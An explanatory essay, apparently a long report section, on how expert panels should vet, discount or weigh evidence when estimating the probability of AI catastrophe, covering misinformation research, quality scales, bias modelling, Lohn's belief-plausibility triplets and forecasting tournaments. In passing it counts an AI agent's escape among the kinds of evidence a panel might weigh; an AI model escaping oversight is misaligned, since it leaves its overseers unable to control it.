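Psychologists have also studied how people respond to corrected misinformation. In a typical experiment, people read that a warehouse fire started near some stored paint, then learn that there was no paint, but still mention paint when asked about the smoke. Estimates of how much influence the misinformation keeps after a correction vary widely. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation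 of −0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis by Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracín and others, with 6,878 participants, put the effect at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations.

Selective publication may explain part of this gap. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, suspect that researchers who study persistent beliefs avoid publishing results where beliefs barely persisted, and that researchers who study corrections avoid publishing results where the corrections failed.

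Chan and Albarracín's reply was part of a dispute over their meta-analysis of misinformation about science, which concluded that attempts to debunk it were "on average, not successful". They got this result by combining the effect of each correction with the effect of the misinformation that remained, counted as a negative. The blog Data Colada compared this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds, loses 5, averages the 5 pounds lost with the 5 not lost, and decides that the diet did nothing. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, also attribute the null result to how the effects were pooled. Chan and Albarracín defend their method, but report that corrections alone had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. In their earlier meta-analysis, which wasn't limited to science, the figure was between 1.14 and 1.33. So corrections about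 science do work, though apparently less well than others.

AI experts are in a worse position than most participants in these experiments. Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came late. Another meta-analysis, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), found a correlation of 0.48 between corrections and belief for misinformation that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. An AI researcher may have been hearing the same argument from respected colleagues for ten years, and an afternoon of vetting probably won't remove its influence.

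Suppose the expert in the example discards the experiment, but it still doubles her odds instead of quadrupling them. She will then say 9.5%, close to the 8.9% she would have reached by discounting it. The error does little harm here, but only by luck, and her panel will wrongly report that the experiment did not influence her estimate.

People seem to disregard evidence more easily when they understand why they should. Ross and colleagues told some participants that their results were fake and also explained belief perseverance to them, which was generally enough to remove their false beliefs about their own ability. Steblay and her co-authors also think jurors may be more likely to disregard evidence when the judge gives a reason.

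How well people disregard evidence depends partly on why they are told to. Sklansky reviewed 33 studies of mock jurors and found that instructions to disregard evidence sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. In one of the studies, jurors ignored a secret recording when told that it was unreliable, but did so less consistently when told that the police had obtained it illegally. This is understandable, because an illegal recording can still be accurate. Vetting panels usually discard sources for being unreliable or uninformative, so their task may be easier than the average result from jury studies suggests. In another study, jurors who deliberated together ignored inadmissible testimony completely, while those who decided alone ignored it only partly, which is also encouraging for a panel.

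On the other hand, in a third study, explaining the law made jurors less willing to ignore a defendant's earlier conviction, and Sklansky notes that researchers have replicated almost none of these specific results. Rewording the explanation is also unlikely to help much, judging by the title of a paper on four experiments by Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

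### Whose views decide what survives

Even if experts could forget whatever they discarded, they would still have to choose what to discard. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 48 students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One study found a deterrent effect and the other did not. The researchers swapped the studies' methods for some of the students, so that neither method was always paired with the same conclusion. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better conducted, and found detailed faults in the other. After reading both studies, both sides also said their views had become stronger. The researchers called this biased assimilation.

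A vetting panel could easily repeat the pattern, since its task is to find faults in studies. Its members may also be influenced by more than their beliefs. Beard and colleagues report that Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of nuclear war, openly picked his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". A panel that worries about its reputation might do the same without saying so.

Some suspicion of unwelcome results is reasonable. If the expert in the example thinks catastrophe unlikely, a result that points towards catastrophe should make her trust the experiment less. By Bayes' rule, the result lowers her probability that the experiment is informative from 50% to about 32%. Her estimate of 8.9% already allows for this, because the rule updates her beliefs about the experiment and the catastrophe together. Suppose she instead lowers the experiment's probability of being informative to 32%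 first, then calculates a new estimate from her 5% prior. She gets 7.2%, which is too low because she has used her prior twice, first to judge the experiment and then to calculate the estimate.

Blind vetting should prevent this. The vetters would read how an experiment worked and judge its quality before learning what it found. Even imagining a different result seems to help. In a 1984 follow-up, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston told students to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This removed the bias, while telling students to be fair and objective did not. Blind vetting suits experiments and surveys, but not conceptual arguments for misalignment, because vetters can't judge whether an argument is sound without knowing its conclusion.

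Another remedy is to have vetters with opposing views challenge each other's sources. This works only if somebody can tell a good objection from a bad one. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises 2019 research by Jacqueline Austin Chorn, in which judges, lawyers and mock jurors were largely insensitive to the scientific quality of expert evidence. AI researchers should do better in their own field, but they would also need a rule for disagreements like those between Dana and Eli.

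The remaining remedy is to fix the rules in advance, but a 1999 study shows how little this can settle. Peter Jüni and his colleagues took 17 trials comparing two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. They used 25 published quality scales to sort the trials into better and worse ones, then looked at what each group showed about the newer form.

| What the trials showed | Number of scales |
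|---|---|
| No clear advantage in the better trials, an advantage in the worse ones | 6 |
| An advantage in the better trials, no clear advantage in the worse ones | 7 |
| Similar results in both | 12 |

Depending on the quality scale, the better trials suggested that the newer drug reduced the risk of clots by 10% to 37%. Someone who threw out the "worse" trials could have concluded that the newer drug was superior or that it wasn't, depending on which scale they chose. *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* describes the same problem in cancer research, where the number of head and neck cancer comparisons from high-quality studies ranged from 2 to 14 depending on the scale.

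Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for medical reviews, now tells reviewers not to use quality scales, but some still do. *A critique of narrative reviews of the evidence-base for ECT in depression*, a paper on electroconvulsive therapy, accuses a rival team of making up a scale that exaggerated how many trials were poor. The scale gave trials as much credit for including patients' own ratings as for assigning patients to treatments at random.

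Jüni and his colleagues did find one specific flaw that mattered. Trials in which outcome assessors knew who had received which drug exaggerated the benefit by about 35% on average, with a margin of error from 1% to 57%. They concluded that reviewers should examine such flaws separately instead of adding them up into a score. This favours vetting by particular questions, but they could identify the flaw because they had trials with and without it to compare. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, because no set of past forecasts exists that would show, for instance, whether artificial laboratory scenarios mislead people more often than conceptual arguments do. A panel has to choose its rules by judgement, so people like Dana and Eli would probably disagree about those too.

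### What discarding throws away

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence, properly used, cannot lower a person's expected utility, meaning how well she expects to do on average. Suppose she has to choose an action a and could first look at evidence that will turn out in one of several ways e. Write U(a, e) for the expected utility of action a once she knows e. If she doesn't look, she has to choose one action for all cases, and the best she can expect is

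max over a of [ Σₑ P(e) × U(a, e) ]

If she looks first, she can choose the best action in each case, so she expects

Σₑ P(e) × [ max over a of U(a, e) ]

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because whatever the evidence turns out to be, she can still take the action she would have chosen without it. She will switch only when she expects another action to do better. If she would choose the same action whatever she saw, the two quantities are equal and the evidence neither helps nor hurts.

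Choosing a forecast is also an action, and the Brier score can stand in for utility, with lower scores being better. The example needs one more piece, which is what the expert would have said if the result had not appeared. Assuming that her 5% prior and her even odds on the experiment are both right, the expected scores are:

| Treatment of the experiment | Forecast if the result appears | Forecast if it does not | Expected Brier score |
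|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 17.4% | 1.3% | 0.0494 |
| Discounted | 8.9% | 2.8% | 0.0466 |
| Discarded | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |

Discounting the experiment does best, as Good's theorem implies. Discarding it does better than taking it at face value. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that evidence is used properly, because taking a doubtful source at face value is not proper use.

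The theorem assumes that getting the evidence takes no money, time or attention, and that knowing it has no side effects, such as making other people behave differently. It also assumes that the person updates by Bayes' rule. "Expected" means expected according to her own probabilities, so the theorem, like Bayes' rule itself, doesn't guarantee calibration.

The best argument for discarding evidence is that real people don't update this way. People who became more confident as they read more, or who let useless details dilute useful ones, were not using free evidence properly. If experts can't discount evidence reliably, their choice may be between the first and last rows of the table, in which case they should discard the experiment.

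However, discounting doesn't have to be very accurate to beat discarding, at least with these numbers. Suppose the expert keeps treating the experiment as having a 50% chance of being informative, but the true chance is different. Her forecasts will still score better than a constant 5% as long as the true chance is above about 27%. Below that, she would do better to discard the experiment and forecast 5%.

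### Weighing sources instead

Other methods keep doubtful sources but reduce their influence. GRADE does this only in words, by attaching a low rating, while at least two others do it with numbers.

One is evidential reasoning, which Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel recommend for estimating the risk of human extinction. As Beard and colleagues describe it, the assessor states what each piece of evidence contributes to her beliefs, leaving out what she believed beforehand. She might decide that humanity's record of adapting to new environments supports a 30% probability that we survive the next thousand years and a 10% probability that we don't. The two need not add up to 100%, and the other 60% is uncommitted because the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A mathematical rule then combines the contributions from all the evidence.

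A standard way to discount a source in this kind of system is to multiply both figures by its reliability. If the assessor thought the record of adaptation only half reliable, it would support survival at 15% and extinction at 5%, with 80% uncommitted. The source would still favour survival by three to one, but it would have less influence when she combined it with the others. Discarding the source would leave all 100% uncommitted. Since each source has its own figures, a critic can dispute one of them without guessing the assessor's prior. Beard and colleagues thought in 2020 that nobody had yet applied the method well to existential risk.

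The other method comes from medicine. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, object that reviewers who set a minimum standard for studies draw an arbitrary line, discard useful evidence below it, and ignore flaws in the studies above it. In their alternative, reviewers first state the question exactly. For each study, they then describe an idealised version, the study the researchers would have run if nothing had gone wrong. They compare the real study with the idealised one to find problems of rigour, such as patients dropping out, and compare the idealised one with the question to find problems of relevance, such as the wrong dose.

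Assessors then estimate how far each problem might have shifted the result, and how unsure they are. In the simplest version, the combined estimate is

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − bᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + vᵢ + t²)

Here yᵢ is the result of study i and bᵢ is the assessors' best guess at its total bias. The weight wᵢ depends on the study's ordinary sampling error (sᵢ²), the assessors' uncertainty about the bias (vᵢ) and any unexplained differences between studies (t²). If t² is 0, sᵢ² is 1 and vᵢ is 3, the study gets a quarter of the weight it would get if the assessors were certain about its bias. A study whose bias is very uncertain gets a weight close to zero, but never exactly zero.

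The method also allows some blind vetting. Different people can judge rigour and relevance, and those who judge relevance need only the description of the idealised study, so they don't have to see the results. Turner, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2012) divided the work this way in *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, which examined an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Four assessors, mostly statisticians, judged the rigour of ten studies, and four experts on the treatment judged their relevance. Each group discussed the studies, but its members wrote down their estimates independently.

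Britain's health advisory body had based its main conclusions on only two of the ten studies. A conventional analysis of all ten gave an odds ratio of 0.25 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.36), meaning the injection cut the odds of developing antibodies by three-quarters. After the adjustment for bias, the odds ratio was 0.31 (0.17 to 0.56). The treatment still clearly worked, but the evidence was much less precise than it had seemed.

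Weighing also makes disagreements easier to handle, because a panel can average two weights but not a "keep" and a "discard". Suppose Dana and Eli both start at 5% and consider the experiment from the example. If Dana keeps it at face value and Eli discards it, they end at 17.4% and 5%. If she gives it an 80% chance of being informative and he gives it 20%, they end at 13% and 6.3%. The gap is about half as large, and they can see that they disagree only about the chance that the experiment is informative.

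Only part of this carries over to AI catastrophe. Turner and her colleagues could combine their studies because they all estimated the effect of the same treatment. A survey, an argument and an AI agent's escape don't measure a common quantity, so a panel would have to translate each into a likelihood ratio before adjusting anything. Evidential reasoning is better suited to such a mixture, but it depends even more on the assessor's judgement.

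The weights are also opinions. Turner and her co-authors first tried their method in the 2009 paper, on eight of the ten studies and without specialists in the treatment. That time, adjusting for bias made the injection look about 10% more effective. In 2012, with two more studies and different assessors, the adjustment made it look less effective. The variance roughly tripled both times, so the two groups of assessors agreed that the original figures were too precise but disagreed about the direction of the error.

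## The case that no procedure can calibrate these probabilities

Turner and her colleagues were estimating how often women develop the antibodies, which doctors can count, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think the probabilities are therefore guesses, however much work goes into them. They made the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and republished it in the newsletter in autumn 2026, when p(doom) was suddenly in the news. In a new preface, they write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones.

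They object to governments basing policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe, but not to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them privately. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, disadvantages everyone who would have benefited from them, and it owes those people a justification. An expert's estimate of 10% can justify the restriction only if the expert can defend that number to a sceptic.

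### Three ways to convince a sceptic

One way to estimate a probability is induction, the insurer's method of counting similar past cases. The hard part is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that this choice might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. They quote Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

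People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction by AI from the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. They concede that forecasting AI extinction differs from forecasting politics in degree, so a critic could accept their reasoning and still draw the line somewhere else.

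A forecaster could also deduce the probability from a theory that both sides accept, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often impacts larger than any they have seen would occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain. That rests on much shakier assumptions, and it doesn't address loss of control.

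Extending a trend from small AI disasters to large ones doesn't look promising either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trendline, and that the trendline would describe present AI, while people are worried about future AI. Harford is a little more hopeful that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, which people can observe.

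That leaves judgement, but participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament still disagreed widely after months of trying to change one another's minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, the median was 0.38% and the middle half ran from about zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

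The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The spread shows that most of the forecasters must be far from the right answer, but not that all of them are. Véliz herself suspects that the superforecasters are closer, and Narayanan and Kapoor would also trust them over the AI experts if they had to choose. Both preferences rely on the superforecasters' track records.

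### Track records and rare events

A good forecasting record in one subject may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if someone with a superb record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start expecting aliens. They think AI extinction is about as different from anything forecasters have been right about as an alien landing is from an election.

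They also argue that track records can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they consider, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If they forecast different sets of events, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the first forecaster had a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, each would need about a hundred million.

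The figure of a trillion depends heavily on the assumption that the forecasters face different events, because luck in which events each one gets swamps the tiny difference between them. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 would be enough, of which some 800 would have a true probability below 1%. A simpler check needs even fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she has probably been overestimating, since there was only a 5% chance of that result if she was right. So we can detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks if we have a few hundred rare events of the right kind. For AI catastrophe we don't have even one, because there is no reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mainly relies on that gap.

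An estimate that nobody can check may still be accurate, so the argument shows only that nobody could know whether a procedure had calibrated the probabilities. For a government that has to defend a policy in public, that uncertainty is nearly as bad as knowing the procedure had failed.

### What is left for vetting

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, and the preface calls that work extremely valuable. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects or performance on well-designed tests, because these occur often enough to show who predicts them well. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or ask them to stop forecasting.

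They also accept that rare disasters deserve attention. In their follow-up essay, AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they agree that governments spend far too little on preparing for pandemics and large cyberattacks. They see nothing wrong with multiplying probabilities by losses to show this for biological risks, but they object to doing the same for existential risk from AI.

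They do ask forecasters to explain clearly their process and the evidence they considered. A record of a vetting session would be a good explanation. A minister could see that a panel's 4% rests mainly on two conceptual arguments and one incident, read the objections to each, and decide whether that is enough to justify a restriction. But she couldn't learn from the record whether the 4% should have been 0.4%.

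Narayanan and Kapoor also raise the problem that no model can calculate the risk if the model itself is wrong, which Ord and colleagues met with particle colliders. A panel will still have to guess how much to allow for this, however long it examines its arguments.

### Belief and Plausibility

If experts are mostly ignorant about AI catastrophe, perhaps they should report the ignorance too. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to do it. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks us to imagine a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. He gives three reasonable answers to slightly different questions about rolling a star:

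- 1/6, because we know that one face in six has a star. This is the Belief in a star, the strength of the evidence for it.
- 4/6, because we know that only two faces lack one. This is the Plausibility of a star, or what remains after we subtract the evidence against it.
- 1/3, because one of the three faces we have seen has a star. This is a probability, and it assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones.

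The gap between Belief and Plausibility, here 3/6, represents our ignorance. If we saw the die's hidden faces, both figures would equal the probability.

Like evidential reasoning, Lohn's scheme leaves part of the total uncommitted. Experts on AI catastrophe would state a triplet, [C, N, I], for their certainty that it will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other figures follow:

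Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can both say 25% and mean very different things by it.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant, and most of it is reassuring. The second has little evidence, and it leans three to one against catastrophe. New evidence should barely change the first expert's probability but could move the second's almost anywhere. Large disagreements can be misleading too. Lohn shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptic had much more evidence against it.

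The formula for probability is the weakest part of the scheme, because it leaves ignorance out. An expert with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it might have the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75]. The formula puts her probability at 100%, though her evidence doesn't justify certainty. If she split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, she would say 62.5%, and the nearly ignorant expert in the table would say 49.9% instead of 25%. Any way of dividing up the ignorance amounts to choosing a prior, so Lohn's triplets show how much an estimate depends on a prior but don't get rid of priors.

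An analyst can discount an unreliable expert by the same multiplication as in evidential reasoning. If she says 20%, claims no ignorance and is only 30% reliable, her [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes

[0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3] = [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]

Belief falls from 20% to 6%, and Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%. The probability stays at 20%, whereas discounting by likelihood ratio would have moved it back towards the analyst's prior. Lohn acknowledges that experts' ignorance about AI could produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures, which might lead to more aggressive policies.

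Triplets would suit a vetting panel. Suppose a panel starts at [0.2, 0.3, 0.5] and then discards sources that supplied half its support for catastrophe. Moving that support to ignorance gives [0.1, 0.3, 0.6]. Belief drops from 20% to 10%, but Plausibility stays at 70% because the panel has found no new evidence against catastrophe. A single probability would have gone down, and a reader might have taken this as good news.

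### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn's scheme gets messier with more than one expert. He imagines two, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If their remaining 85% and 80% are certainty that it won't happen, he multiplies their figures to see where they agree and conflict:

both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

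Two popular rules treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the other figures so that they sum to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Lohn also tries logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging for experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% are | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
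|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, from experts who are 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two answers thus support a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Oddly, under both Dempster's and Yager's rules, trusting the experts less raises Belief in catastrophe. Their evidence is mostly against catastrophe, so discounting it leaves less to cancel the little evidence they give for it.

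Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume that the experts contribute independent evidence, so pooling would usually be safer for AI experts, whose sources overlap.

Lohn himself calls the variety of results an important shortcoming, and says policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' Belief and Plausibility figures as they are of their probabilities. Analysts have also had more practice with probabilities. His aim is clearer communication, not greater accuracy. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities but add two questions: how strong is the evidence for the catastrophe, and how strong is the evidence against it? This does nothing for calibration, and it's hard to see how anyone would score a forecast of "Belief 6%, Plausibility 76%" after the deadline had passed.

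### Different models behind one number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI extinction, objects to the use of p(doom). In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that people trade these numbers at parties like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He also says that most people lack the calibration training to give the number any meaning, and that forcing intuitions into numbers may damage the intuitions.

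His most useful objections are that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen, and that a probability of doom should depend on what people do. Suppose Farah and Gus both say 25%. Farah thinks a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development has a 50% chance of happening and would prevent extinction, but that without a halt the chance of extinction is 50%. Gus thinks the risk is 25% with or without a halt, because somebody would carry on in secret. Farah should campaign for a treaty and Gus should think it a waste of time, but their overall number doesn't show this difference.

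A reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI risk lacks the clear baseline that asteroid risk has. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without counting human efforts to deflect them. But AI poses no risk at all without human activity, since people have to build it. Companies also try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons, so it isn't obvious what "doing nothing about the risk" would mean.

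Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters on the thread objected that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, so the question needs a threshold probability. One thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate of it. Others share Yudkowsky's dislike of asking for these probabilities. Neel Nanda, who told Palisade's interviewers "at least 10%", declined to answer on another occasion because he thinks asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes the numbers seem more important than they are.

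### Why state a number at all

Decisions about AI imply something about the probability that it will cause a catastrophe, even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and is certain to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the probability of that catastrophe is below 0.1%. This is only an upper limit, and the government may have other reasons for refusing, but it still had to weigh the risk against the cost or those other reasons.

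*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus, applies this point to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much. Aryeh Englander made a similar reply at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's former home, asking how they can be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if it is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander is happy with that, but thinks the policies should also work if the risk is high, and some cheap, uncontroversial measures probably wouldn't.

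Hickman also argues that vague words hide disagreement. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to common phrases, and their answers differed widely. Numbers can cause misunderstandings too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their p(doom) were about a thousandth of that.

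One of Hickman's own examples supports numbers better than she seems to have intended. She imagines a person who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which he thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

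or one in 100,000, which is ten times his stated total. If he had said "negligible", "somewhat worrying" and "unlikely", nobody could have caught the mistake. A vetting panel could catch many such contradictions, and this wouldn't require a reference class or a single past catastrophe.

Defenders of probabilities don't insist on a single figure either. The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread recommends ranges, which most people can state more honestly than an exact percentage. It also recommends separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk, which would partly answer Yudkowsky's objection. Farah and Gus would disagree openly if each had to give one number assuming a halt and another assuming no halt. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, by a political scientist, accepts percentages as long as everyone understands that they are subjective.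 A range such as 1% to 30% makes that clear, but it is much less useful to a government.

Experts also have to judge other risks without good statistics. Hickman cites the nuclear policy analyst James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to forecasting the 2024 American election from only the contests before 1804, but still thought it worth trying. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its boosters. Nobody had run large trials of shuttle launches. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought about 1 in 100 was realistic. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were roughly right.

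The shuttle case is encouraging, but engineers could test the shuttle's parts and inspect them after each flight. Price accepts that the link between the experts and the technology is much looser for AI, because nobody has yet built the systems in question. He still thinks decision-makers have to use imprecise and contested expert judgements whenever doing nothing is also a choice.

Price and his opponents disagree most deeply about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high, for example that people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates may be too low, because they think the burden falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. Price puts it on those who want to dismiss the risk, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe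 would do far more harm than a false alarm. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. By that standard even a 0.1% chance of extinction is 10,000 times too high, so vetting that lowered an estimate from 10% to 1% wouldn't change what Price thinks we should do. It wouldn't change Narayanan and Kapoor's advice either, because they don't think either number could justify restricting AI.

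## Does challenging evidence make estimates more accurate?

Researchers can test whether vetting makes estimates more accurate only on problems whose answers they already know, which rules out AI catastrophe. They have run such tests on a method that intelligence agencies teach their analysts.

### Analysts and a problem with a known answer

The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then marks in each cell whether the item is consistent with the hypothesis. She removes items that fit all the hypotheses equally well, since they can't help her choose. Then she favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. ACH therefore requires analysts to both challenge and discard evidence, as vetting does.

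*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested ACH on 50 intelligence analysts. Half had just learned the method and used it. The others, from the same cohort, had no ACH training and could work however they liked. All of them estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They were given statistics about the tribes, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities and compare the analysts' answers with them.

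The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, the skill that vetting is supposed to exercise, but the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. They were also slightly more coherent, meaning they came closer to obeying the rules of probability, such as that the chances of belonging to the four tribes must add up to 100%. This result is awkward for supporters of vetting, but it is what you would expect if vetting only filters the inputs.

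In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) coded the written notes of 50 analysts, apparently from the same experiment, to see how they had reasoned. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have increased inconsistency and error. Because the analysts skipped steps, the trial seems to have tested an incomplete version of ACH, but AI researchers would probably skip steps too.

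ACH might also fail because of how it turns evidence into a conclusion. In its simplest form, the analyst counts the items that are inconsistent with each hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. Two items count weakly against the first, each being 1.2 times as probable if the second is true. One item counts strongly against the second, being 10 times as probable if the first is true. The count is two against one, so the analyst favours the second hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives odds for the first of

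10 / (1.2 × 1.2) ≈ 6.9

or a probability of 87%. Every item in her table was sound and she classified each one correctly, but she still picked the wrong hypothesis. A rule that only keeps or discards sources has a similar weakness, because it treats everything that survives alike unless the panel also estimates how strong each source is.

Mandel and his co-authors got a much larger improvement by recalculating the analysts' probabilities. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent. For example, if an analyst gave the four tribes 20%, 30%, 35% and 45%, the total would be 130%, and one way to correct this is to subtract 7.5 points from each. They then averaged the adjusted figures across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%.

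Averaging reduces error when people err in different directions. If the right answer is 30% and two analysts say 15% and 40%, they are wrong by 12.5 points on average, but the average of their answers is wrong by only 2.5. Organisers could easily average estimates of AI catastrophe, and many do. But averaging can't remove an error that most of the panel shares, and the correction for coherence can do little when each expert gives a single probability for a single event.

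Discussion has a better record than ACH in tests with known answers. In the geopolitical competition that Moore and colleagues studied, some forecasters worked alone and others worked in teams that shared information and divided up the research. Teamwork somewhat improved accuracy, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. The best forecasts came from combining the judgements of small teams of superforecasters and pushing the result towards 0 or 1. But these teams could learn from questions that were resolved every few months.

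### The persuasion tournament

The largest attempt to have people argue about AI catastrophe before settling on a number was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks and climate change. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

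1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of the other teams and could revise a last time.

Participants also explained their reasoning at every stage, writing about five million words in total. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to write explanations that would persuade others to change their views. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

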